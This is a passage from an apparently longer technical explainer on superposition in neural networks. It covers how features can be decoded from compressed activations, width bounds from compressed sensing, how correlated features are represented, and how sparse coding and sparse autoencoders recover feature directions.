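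At any tolerance below 1/2, sufficiently rare features in an antipodal pair are therefore in non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature may still be present in the representation when a linear probe for it scores poorly. The low score only rules out an accurate linear estimate of the feature's value.

Whether we can read a feature back also depends on how we score the probe. The linear estimate of feature 1 reproduces only half of the variance, but it is good at classifying whether the feature is on. If we answer yes when the estimate exceeds 0.35, then at $p = 0.1$ we are wrong only when both features are on, which happens in 1% of inputs. Always answering no would be wrong in 10%.

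### Several inputs with the same activation

Some errors are unavoidable with any decoder. In the triangle, the three columns sum to zero, so three equally active features give $h = 0$, the same activation as an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that this happens even though the three directions are as far apart as possible. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes $h$.

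The unit pentagon has less obvious collisions. Number its features in order around the circle, with $W_1 = (1, 0)$. Features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1, at 72 degrees on either side. If both neighbours have the value 1, their vertical parts cancel and their horizontal parts add up:

$$W_2 + W_5 = (0.309 + 0.309,\ 0) = 0.618\,W_1.$$

Feature 1 alone at 0.618 gives exactly the same activation.

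A decoder receives only $h$, so it must give the same output for both inputs. Feature 1 is 0.618 in one input and 0 in the other, so any output will be wrong by at least 0.309 on one of them. More computation doesn't help, because the missing information is not in $h$.

Knowing that features are sparse helps a decoder choose between inputs with the same activation. Suppose active features take the values 0.618 and 1 equally often. The input with only feature 1 active, at 0.618, has probability $\tfrac12 p(1-p)^4$, and the input with only its two neighbours active, both at 1, has probability $\tfrac14 p^2(1-p)^3$. The single-feature input is therefore $2(1-p)/p$ times as likely, or 38 times at $p = 0.05$. The other inputs with this activation have four or five active features and are much rarer. A decoder that always chose the single-feature input would be right about 97% of the time, but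 it would misread the two-neighbour input every time it occurred.

Elhage and colleagues warned that if too many features are active at once, one activation can have several possible reconstructions. In the pentagon, two active features are already enough. The activation $h = (0.53, 0.10)$ fits each of these inputs:

- feature 1 at 0.50 and feature 2 at 0.10
- feature 1 at 0.66 and feature 3 at 0.16
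- feature 2 at 0.91 and feature 5 at 0.81

Each of the three pairs has two active features, so sparsity alone doesn't favour any of them. A decoder that picks the smallest total feature value would return the pair at 0.50 and 0.10, which is the least likely of the three if active values are uniformly distributed. The features in that pair are 72 degrees apart, so they spread their activations over a larger area of the plane and are less likely to produce any particular one. The other two pairs, whose features are 144 degrees apart, are each about 1.6 times as likely.

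### What a ReLU layer misses

Even when $h$ determines the input, the toy model's own decoder may not recover it. In the first worked example, the triangle received the input $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$ and returned $(0.6, 0, 0)$. If we know that at most two of the three features are active, we can recover the input exactly from the decoder's dot products, which were $0.6$, $0$ and $-0.6$. Subtracting the smallest from all three gives $1.2$, $0.6$ and $0$, and dividing by $1.5$ gives the original $0.8$, $0.4$ and $0$. This works for every input with at most two active features, because adding the same amount to all three features is the only change to the input that leaves $h$ the same.

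The procedure compares the three dot products with each other, whereas a ReLU acts on each one separately. For a single ReLU to return $x_1$ exactly, its readout direction $v$ must satisfy $v \cdot W_1 = 1$. It must also satisfy $v \cdot W_2 = v \cdot W_3 = 0$, since feature 2 or feature 3 may be active at the same time as feature 1. But only the zero vector is perpendicular to both $W_2$ and $W_3$, so no such $v$ exists.

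O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that if two or more features can be active together, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity on each output can't recover every allowed input, even where a stronger method could. Their theorem is about the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, which estimates feature values from activations, as a decoder does here. On synthetic data, more elaborate procedures inferred the feature values much better with little extra computation.

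A linear readout can fail even to detect which features are on. Suppose every pentagon feature is either 0 or 1 and at most two are on. The 16 possible inputs have 16 different activations, so a lookup table could recover them all. But no straight line separates the activations with feature 1 on from those with feature 1 off. The activation is $(1, 0)$ when only feature 1 is on, $(0.19, 0.59)$ when features 1 and 3 are on, and $(0.19, -0.59)$ when features 1 and 4 are on. When features 2 and 5 are on, the activation is $(0.62, 0)$, which lies inside the triangle formed by those three points. Any line that has all three points on one side therefore has $(0.62, 0)$ on that side too.

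Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also point out that a boundary that is flat in the space of features need not stay flat after compression. They tested a decoder that was given the true directions and solved a separate optimisation problem for each activation. It recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried, including for combinations held out of the training data. Because the decoder was given the directions, this result doesn't address the separate problem of finding them.

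### Compressed sensing

This kind of optimisation comes from compressed sensing. A standard method, $\ell_1$ minimisation, finds the $x$ that minimises $\sum_i |x_i|$ subject to $Wx = h$. This favours inputs with few active features without counting them directly.

The method can be exact only if no two inputs with at most $k$ active features give the same $h$. If two such inputs did, $W$ would map their difference, which has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, to zero. Uniqueness for every such input therefore requires every set of up to $2k$ columns of $W$ to be linearly independent, which is possible only if $m \ge 2k$. This condition allows feature values of either sign. When features are never negative, a weaker condition can be enough. For example, the triangle allows the values of two active features to be recovered from two dimensions.

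Even when only one sparse input could have produced $h$, $\ell_1$ minimisation may not find it. A standard sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which means that $W$ changes the length of every sparse vector only slightly. Random matrices satisfy it with high probability once $m$ is about $k \log(n/k)$, and $\ell_1$ minimisation then recovers every $k$-sparse input (one with at most $k$ active features) exactly. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* extends the method to noisy activations and inputs that are only approximately sparse, where small changes in $h$ cause only small changes in the recovered input.

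### The width that a linear decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide the hidden layer must be for one linear map to estimate every feature to within $\varepsilon$ on every $k$-sparse input with values between $-1$ and $1$. They allow any choice of columns and readouts.

A width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough to keep the interference in each feature's readout below $\varepsilon$. In that many dimensions, random unit-length columns have pairwise dot products smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. If we read each feature along its own column, at most $k$ active features interfere, and together they contribute less than $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$.

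They also prove that the width must be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$. The overlaps $v_i \cdot W_j$ between readouts and columns form an $n \times n$ matrix with rank at most $m$ and values near 1 on the diagonal. A low-rank matrix with such a diagonal can't be small everywhere else, so if $m$ is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value. There are then enough of these pairs that some readout overlaps this strongly with $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and turning on those $k$ features together produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

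Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't remove the near-$k^2$ requirement if the task is to identify which features are on in every $k$-sparse on-off input. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of the linear readout's values, so if its output separates "on" from "off", a threshold on the linear readout does too.

### Why the bounds do not conflict

Linear decoding seems to need a width near $k^2$, but Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that a width proportional to $k$ can be enough for a linear readout. The two results set different goals. Garg and colleagues require one network to succeed on every sparse input. Vompa fixes the set of active features, draws the columns at random, and asks for success with high probability. Without noise, all errors are below $\varepsilon$ with probability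 at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With random columns, the interference on a readout is a sum of up to $k$ overlaps, each about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size. Their signs vary, so they partly cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires a width proportional to $k$. On a few inputs, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt{m}$. Keeping the interference below $\varepsilon$ on those inputs too requires a width proportional to $k^2$.

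| Decoder | Inputs it has to handle | Error allowed | Width (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every $k$-sparse input in $[-1, 1]$ | $\varepsilon$ per feature | between $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ and $k^2 \log n$ |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | every $k$-sparse on-off input | no misclassified feature | at least $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ |
| One linear map, random columns | a fixed set of $k$ active features, with high probability | $\varepsilon$ per feature | $k \log n$ is enough |
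| $\ell_1$ minimisation, suitable columns | every $k$-sparse input | none | $k \log(n/k)$ is enough |

For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a width of about 920 for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. They note that a typical transformer width, 4,096, lies between the two. They get both figures by setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so the comparison is only rough. The lower bound for graded values doesn't apply to this example, because Garg and colleagues prove it only for $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{n}$, and the right-hand side is 2.2 here. Their version for on-off features requires only $k < \sqrt{n}$, which holds here.

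The constants can matter as much as the powers of $k$. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$ in the same example, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for a 1% chance of failure. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every input, would need about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

### Where the toy model fits in

The toy model has no fixed $k$, since each feature is active independently with probability $p$. Elhage and colleagues convert between the two settings by taking $k$ to be about $pn$, the average number of active features. The compressed-sensing width $k \log(n/k)$ then becomes

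$$n\,p\,\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats the compressed sensing bound as a limit on how much superposition the toy model can have, since compressed sensing can use much more powerful decoders than the model's single layer.

Guo and colleagues derived the same critical width for a trained autoencoder to represent all its features. This is smaller than the width near $k^2$ that one might expect when the decoder is only a ReLU layer, because training minimises the average error, which allows large errors on rare combinations of features.

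A network can represent every feature and still recover their values inaccurately. Guo and colleagues estimate that, at the critical width, the error per feature is half the error from dropping the feature, which corresponds to a recovery score of about 1/2. The error falls as $1/m$, so reaching a score of 0.95 takes about ten times the width. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, that means roughly 2,650 dimensions instead of 265. Whether the narrower network has all 10,000 features in superposition therefore depends on how much error we tolerate.

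### Reading only the signs

A decoder may need much less than the exact activation to identify which features are active. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) replicated the toy model in five networks, with 20 to 200 features and 5 or 20 hidden dimensions. Its decoder kept only the sign of each hidden coordinate and compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for each feature, without using $W$. This identified between 88% and 100% of the features the networks represented. Projecting $h$ onto each feature's own direction did equally well in all five networks.

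The signs of a hidden activation's coordinates don't determine how strongly a feature is active. When feature $i$ is the only active feature, $h = x_i W_i$ has the same signs at $x_i = 0.1$ as at $x_i = 1$. Nalagatla and colleagues measured what else is lost by replacing the size of every coordinate with the average size for that input, then running the network's own decoder. This preserved the activation's overall size but removed the differences in size between its coordinates. With 5 dimensions, the reconstruction kept 63 to 70% of the variance that the full activation explained. With 20 dimensions, it kept only 44 to 56%, even though the signs still identified every represented feature.

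The method works only if each feature can have its own sign pattern. Five coordinates give 32 patterns, enough for the 16 or 17 features that networks of that width represented. Two coordinates give only four, so at least two of the five features in a pentagon must share a pattern unless a column lies exactly on an axis. Projection still distinguishes those two easily, because their directions are 72 degrees apart.

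The result also does not make any single hidden coordinate meaningful on its own, because each feature's sign pattern depends on the arbitrary choice of hidden axes.

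## What is represented when features occur together?

In the basic toy model, the features are independent, so the presence of one gives no information about the others. Real features often occur together. For example, a picture that contains fur usually contains ears and eyes too. Training on correlated features changes how a network arranges its feature directions, and sometimes leads it to store a single number for two features. Correlation also makes recovering a feature from $h$ weaker evidence that $h$ represents it, because a decoder can infer the feature from others that usually accompany it.

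### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues included both correlated and anticorrelated sets of features in their data. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all zero or all active, but their values when active are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* first describes models trained with two hidden dimensions and four features, grouped into two pairs. The two features in a pair took directions at right angles to each other if they were correlated, and opposite directions if they were anticorrelated.

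The loss explains both results. If two features always occur together and point in opposite directions, they cancel each other whenever they are active. With uniform values, the pair's average squared error is $1/3$. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other. A plane has room for two such pairs, one along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the other along $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. When only one pair is active, the ReLU sets the other pair's negative outputs to zero, and the reconstruction is exact.

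The network fails to reconstruct an antipodal pair only when both features are active, which never happens in an anticorrelated set. Features that exclude each other can therefore share a dimension even if they are often active. Two such pairs on perpendicular axes let the network reconstruct four features from two dimensions without error at any level of sparsity.

Three correlated pairs don't fit in a plane with this arrangement, so the six directions formed a hexagon with the two features of each pair side by side. Neighbours in a hexagon add half of each other's value to their outputs. This is less harmful than cancelling, because a feature receives interference from its partner only when it is active itself, and shorter columns can correct for the average size of that interference.

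A larger model, with ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, also represented correlated features in nearly perpendicular directions. It stored all 20 features, but when only one set is active, its features hardly interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks behave similarly, researchers could treat some subsets of the data as free of superposition.

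Correlations also make the arrangement more consistent between trained models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten models for each type of input correlation and compared the cosines of the angles between their class directions. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two models' cosines was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 for a global correlation structure. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

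### The collapse of three pairs

The hexagon appears only when the features are rare. As Elhage and colleagues made each of the three pairs more likely to be active, the two directions in one pair merged into one, and then the same happened in the other pairs.

| Probability that a pair is active | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | a hexagon, with all six directions distinct |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
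| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above 0.5 | the solution most like principal component analysis |

According to Elhage and colleagues, a network with room for only one of two paired features, $a$ and $b$, stores their principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and discards $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. For uniform active values, the stored component has variance $7p/12 - p^2/2$ and the discarded one has variance $p/12$. At $p = 0.05$, the stored component's variance is almost seven times as large.

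In McGrath's "confused feature" solution with one hidden dimension, $h = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and both outputs equal $(a+b)/2$. When the features always occur together, its error is $p/12$. The error is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for storing $a$ and outputting the average of $b$, and $p/3$ for an antipodal pair. At $p = 0.05$, these three errors are about 0.004, 0.016 and 0.017.

During training, a network can first learn a linear solution like principal component analysis and later move to a better nonlinear one. This happened when a network represented two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions.

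### Does the merged direction represent a, b, both or a third feature?

The recovery score favours "both". The best estimate of either feature from $h$ is $(a+b)/2$, with a mean squared error of $p/24$, so each feature has a score of

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{8 - 6p},$$

or about 0.87 at $p = 0.05$. With a tolerance of 0.15, the pair even meets the definition of superposition that requires recovery, because the two columns overlap and one decoder scores at least 0.85 on both features.

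However, most of this score comes from detecting whether the pair is present. A decoder that detected only this, and output 0.5 for each active feature, would score 0.74. On inputs where the pair is active, $h$ accounts for only half of the remaining variation in either feature. The inputs $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ give the same $h$, so no decoder can determine which feature is stronger.

A researcher who considered only $a$ could make a good case that the network represents $a$. The column for $a$ is not zero, $h$ rises when $a$ rises, and a probe for $a$ would score 0.87. This evidence is correct, but it supports the same claim about $b$ equally well. The claim about $a$ would mislead only if someone took it to mean that the direction is specific to $a$. If $a$ appeared alone, which never happens in the training data, the network would output half of $a$'s value for both $a$ and $b$.

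The activation $h$ can be read as representing a third feature, the scaled sum $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, because it equals that quantity exactly. The usual reason for calling such a sum a mixture is also weaker here, since $a$ and $b$ are no longer independently sparse. On the other hand, the loss measures the errors in $a$ and $b$ separately, and a larger network could lower its loss by separating them because their values differ when they are active.

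Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether a group of numbers is a single feature. The test uses only inputs where the group is active. The group reduces to smaller features if some rotation, plus a constant shift, splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. In the 2022 pairs, the active values of $a$ and $b$ are already independent, so the pair counts as two features. Their sum and difference don't qualify as the two features because they are uncorrelated but not independent. When the sum is close to its maximum of 2, for example, the difference must be close to 0.

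The input therefore contains two features, but the hidden activation $h$ is only one number. It is best described as representing their sum, which indicates whether the pair is present. Whether $h$ also represents $a$ depends on how much error is acceptable and whether $b$ continues to occur with $a$.

A high recovery score doesn't show that a feature affects $h$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ always occur together and the network stores only $a$, with columns $W_a = 1$ and $W_b = 0$. A decoder that outputs 0.5 for $b$ whenever $h$ is positive scores 0.74 on $b$ at $p = 0.05$, although changing $b$ never changes $h$. The score is high because $h$ carries information about $b$ through $a$, so only the column $W_b$ shows whether $b$ itself affects $h$. A column of zeros rules out information about a feature in $h$ only if the other features are independent of it.

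Sparse autoencoders can merge correlated features for a similar reason. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies an autoencoder with a single latent, trained on two features, one of which occurs only with the other. It attributes the merging to having too few latents and to the squared-error loss, which is lower when the autoencoder reconstructs several features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly. When the features are anticorrelated, a latent that tracks one includes a negative component of the other.

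### A toy model trained on words

The 2022 sets have very simple correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto and colleagues, takes its correlations from real text while keeping the features known. It uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one coordinate per word, equal to 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. This bag-of-words representation ignores word order and repetition.

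The same tied ReLU autoencoder was trained on about 1.6 million such inputs, with every feature given equal importance. A feature is still an input coordinate, such as the presence of "December", so every feature's recovery score can be checked exactly. But the features now differ greatly in frequency, and thousands of them are correlated.

### How interference can help

In the standard toy model, interference is an error that the network has to avoid or remove. Prieto and colleagues show that it can instead supply part of the correct answer. Consider the linear model, measure each feature from its average, and write $P = W^TW$ for the overlap matrix. Let $c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}x_j$ be the interference on output $i$, and let $e_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the error. Since $x'_i = P_{ii}x_i + c_i$,

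$$c_i = (1 - P_{ii})\,x_i - e_i.$$

The best linear solution makes $P$ the projection onto the $m$ principal components with the most variance. A projection leaves every vector in its own subspace unchanged. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most $m$, all the data lie in that subspace, so the error is zero and

$$c_i = (1 - P_{ii})\,x_i.$$

The interference then supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own column leaves out.

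The simplest case is two features that are always equal. Both columns are $1/\sqrt2$, and the output for $a$ is $a/2 + b/2 = a$, half of which comes from interference. A larger case has twelve features with values $x_k = \cos(\theta - 30^\circ k)$, where the angle $\theta$ varies from input to input. Their covariance has rank 2, so two dimensions are enough. The columns form a circle, each with a squared length of $1/6$. One sixth of each output comes from its own feature and five sixths from the other eleven.

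In real data the covariance is only approximately low-rank, and the error is the variance outside the top $m$ components. When a few components account for most of the variance, this error is small.

The 2022 pairs are far from low-rank because, as Prieto and colleagues point out, all of their principal components carry substantial variance. Discarding some of these components makes the two features of a pair indistinguishable. The twelve features on the circle, by contrast, keep twelve different directions in the same number of dimensions.

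Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours a projection onto $m$ dimensions over a network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference. The network that relies on the ReLU needs columns with a squared length of about 1, so its squared weights add up to about $n$, while those of the projection add up to exactly $m$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. The gap grows as the hidden layer gets narrower. However, the projection reconstructs well only when features are strongly correlated.

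In an experiment with twelve artificial on-off features whose correlations follow a circle, the ReLU autoencoder's solution depended on its number of hidden dimensions. With fewer than six, it learned the same circle as a linear autoencoder. With six to ten, it stored the features in antipodal pairs and filtered the interference. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that gives each pair its own axis. With twelve, every feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

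### Word clusters and the circle of months

In the model trained on Wikipedia text with 200 hidden dimensions, the columns of related words formed clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight size.

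Words with recovery scores below 0.3 also formed sensible clusters, so a word's position in a cluster doesn't show that the network can reconstruct it. The network had placed these words along directions shared with related words without storing much about each one.

The word "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had recovery scores above 0.5 on validation data, but near zero when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Those words raise the output for "Beatles", while a negative bias and the ReLU usually keep that output at zero when similar words occur without it. The network thus recovers "Beatles" largely from its context. A recovery score measured on natural text combines a word's own effect on $h$ with the effects of the words that usually occur with it, and testing the word alone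 isolates its own effect.

In the text, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month columns form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main directions of variation. Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so "December" raises the output for "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. A linear decoder reached a score of 0.98 for the months, which means they are in linear superposition.

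*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shape is a circle. It studies word embeddings that depend only on how often pairs of words occur together. If this frequency, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on how far apart two months are, then each row of the table of month pairs is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including that of a sphere.

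When Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information about the time of year. A feature's direction can therefore depend on its relations to many features outside its group.

Prieto and colleagues found both mechanisms for handling interference in one network. In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. As the layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular at widths where the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and their model has tied weights.

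### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Some networks arrange feature vectors in circles that correlations between the features can't explain. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers tended to occur together. The learned vectors for the numbers still formed circles.

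To account for this, they distinguish two types of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a text contains "March". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can estimate, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

The two circles look alike but contain different numbers of features. The circle of months consists of twelve presence-coding features, each with its own column. The circle in the addition network comes from two value-coding features, a cosine and a sine, and each number's position on it is given by its values for those features. These two features need not be in superposition.

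A second network learned to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. A linear probe fitted to some of the city vectors predicted the coordinates of the others with a score of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that encode the coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%. In the addition network, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% in the first test and to 3% in the second.

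They suggest telling the two types apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. It does for the months, but the cities and numbers have no such correlations to match. The definitions overlap, since a linear readout that accurately estimates a 0-or-1 property satisfies both. The standard toy model's features also combine the two, because each $x_i$ is either absent or present with some strength. In a merged pair, $h$ preserves the presence of both features but only the sum of their strengths.

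The number of features in a circle also depends on the definition. If points are spread evenly around a circle, no rotation makes their two coordinates independent, because each restricts the other. By the test of Engels and colleagues, such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature, while Prieto and colleagues count two value-coding features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) propose continuity as evidence for the single-feature view. For example, if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days have meaning too. The bag-of-words input has nothing between "January" and "February", so by this standard its months are twelve separate features.

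### Do grouped features need a description of their own?

Ivanov and colleagues argue that treating features as independent directions loses information when their arrangement is meaningful. Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the axis through it. They argue that a method returning five separate vectors does not show which features belong together.

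Their alternative starts from the matrix $F = WW^T$, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. In the example, $F$ scales vectors in the triangle's plane by $3/2$ and vectors along the pair's axis by 2, so each game has its own eigenspace. For each feature, the spectral measure gives the share of its column's squared length in each eigenspace. The column for "rock" lies entirely in the plane.

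But the five vectors already contain all of this, since anyone who has them can calculate $F$. Information is lost only if a researcher discards the vectors or never compares them. $F$ contains less information than the vectors do. For the four arrows in a plane discussed earlier, $F$ is twice the identity matrix whether they form antipodal pairs or coinciding ones. To identify a shape, Ivanov and colleagues return to the overlap matrix, which has a row for every feature. The spectral measure is also defined one feature at a time, so the account adds to the view that each coordinate is a feature rather than replacing it.

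The shape also does not contain every relation between the features. All three dot products in the triangle are $-0.5$, so swapping "rock" and "paper" leaves them unchanged but reverses the rule about which one wins. A later layer would have to supply that rule.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, which reflects a real relation between features, from incidental interference, which only saves space. Independent features also form triangles and antipodal pairs, so these shapes alone don't show that features are related. A shared subspace can also mean different things. In the 2022 experiments, features that share an axis often never occur together, while in a narrow bag-of-words model, words with overlapping directions often do. Telling these cases apart requires the data as well as the weights $W$.

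The case for groups is stronger when nobody knows the coordinates in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that form curved surfaces in activation space. A sparse autoencoder can capture such a surface with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover a small region. In either case, a single latent rarely shows the shape. Bhalla and colleagues therefore want interpretability researchers to treat geometric objects, and not just directions, as basic units.

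In the toy model, every input coordinate is a feature, whatever the network does with it. Whether $h$ represents that feature separately from the others depends on the columns of $W$. The months in the bag-of-words model overlap, but a linear decoder can still recover each one, so it is accurate to call them twelve features and to use the circle to describe how they are related. In a merged pair, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the same vector. Adding that vector to $h$ raises the estimates of both features equally, and no change to $h$ can raise one without the other.

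## Can the features be found from the activations alone?

Anyone who knows $W$ can see that two merged features share a column. Nobody knows the equivalent matrix for a trained network, so researchers try to infer the features and their directions from samples of the hidden activations $h$. They can test this approach on the toy model by inferring the features from $h$ alone and then comparing the result with the true $W$ and $x$.

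The feature directions are identifiable if enough samples determine them, apart from their order, sign and scale. Whether they are identifiable depends on how the feature values are distributed. No number of samples is enough if the values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. When the values are sparse, the directions can be visible in a simple plot, but the usual methods often miss them.

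### Why normally distributed features leave no trace

Suppose the features are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $h = Wx$ is also normal, with mean 0 and covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[hh^T] = W\,\mathbb{E}[xx^T]\,W^T = WW^T.$$

The mean and covariance determine a normal distribution completely. Even infinitely many samples of $h$ therefore reveal $WW^T$ and nothing else.

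Many different sets of columns have the same $WW^T$. For any $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix $R$,

$$(WR)(WR)^T = WRR^TW^T = WW^T.$$

Let the first two features be "cat" and "car", and let $R$ rotate them by 45 degrees. The new columns are $(W_{\text{cat}} + W_{\text{car}})/\sqrt2$ and $(W_{\text{cat}} - W_{\text{car}})/\sqrt2$, and the new features are the sum and difference of the original two, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The new features are also independent and normal with variance 1, so no test on $h$ can distinguish the original pair from the mixtures.

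Here $R$ mixes the features and can change every overlap between them, whereas the rotation discussed at the start turned the hidden space and left the overlap matrix $W^TW$ unchanged. Even the number of features is undetermined. The unit pentagon has $WW^T = 2.5\,I$, and so do two perpendicular columns with a squared length of 2.5, so five Gaussian features in superposition would produce the same round cloud of points as two with a dimension each.

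### How sparsity breaks the tie

Suppose two of the toy model's sparse features are each active 5% of the time with uniform values, and their columns are $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. In a scatter plot of $h$, about 90% of the samples sit at the origin, and 9.5% lie on two line segments that run from the origin along the columns. The remaining 0.25%, where both features are active, fall in the area between the segments. Both feature directions are therefore easy to see in the plot. The sum of the columns points into the nearly empty area, and no sample lies along their difference, because that would require a negative feature value.

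The covariance of $h$ doesn't show any of this, because it is still proportional to $WW^T$. Principal component analysis therefore reveals no more than in the Gaussian case. The information is in higher moments. When a feature's non-zero values are distributed uniformly around zero and $p = 0.05$, its kurtosis is 36, as in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues. The scaled sum of two such features has a kurtosis of 19.5. Mixing independent features moves the kurtosis towards the Gaussian value of 3, so one can look for the directions where it is furthest from 3. This doesn't work for Gaussian features, because their kurtosis is 3 in every direction.

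Properties other than sparsity can also help. For example, if two features are always active and their values are uniformly distributed, the activations fill a parallelogram whose edges are parallel to the columns.

Some ambiguities remain however many samples we have. The segments are unlabeled, so the order of the features is arbitrary. Doubling $W_i$ and halving $x_i$ leaves $h$ unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary unless we know the range of the feature values. If features can be negative, each one produces a line rather than a ray, and the sign of its direction is also arbitrary.

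The number of features can also be unclear from the activations. An antipodal pair produces two opposite rays, but so would a single feature that takes both positive and negative values. A merged pair shares one ray, and a feature whose column is zero has no effect on the plot.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

In higher dimensions nobody can find the rays by eye. Sparse coding looks for them by optimisation. Given samples of $h$, it searches for a dictionary $D$, whose columns are the candidate directions, and for a list of coefficients $z$ for each sample, so as to minimise

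$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

averaged over the samples. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the $\ell_1$ penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards coefficients that are mostly zero. The columns of $D$ must have a fixed length, because otherwise the method could avoid the penalty with tiny coefficients and huge columns.

A common procedure alternates between two steps. It first holds $D$ fixed and solves for the coefficients of every sample, which is the problem of decoding with known directions. It then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts $D$ to reduce the squared error.

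A sparse autoencoder replaces the separate optimisation for each sample with one fast encoder:

$$z = \sigma(Eh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz + d.$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. For latent $z_j$, row $j$ of $E$ is the encoder direction and column $j$ of $D$ is the decoder direction. Training adjusts $E$, $D$ and the biases $c$ and $d$ together. The function $\sigma$ makes most latents zero. It can be a ReLU, combined with the $\ell_1$ penalty, or a JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. It can also be TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each sample, or BatchTopK, which keeps the largest across a batch, so the number kept can vary between samples.

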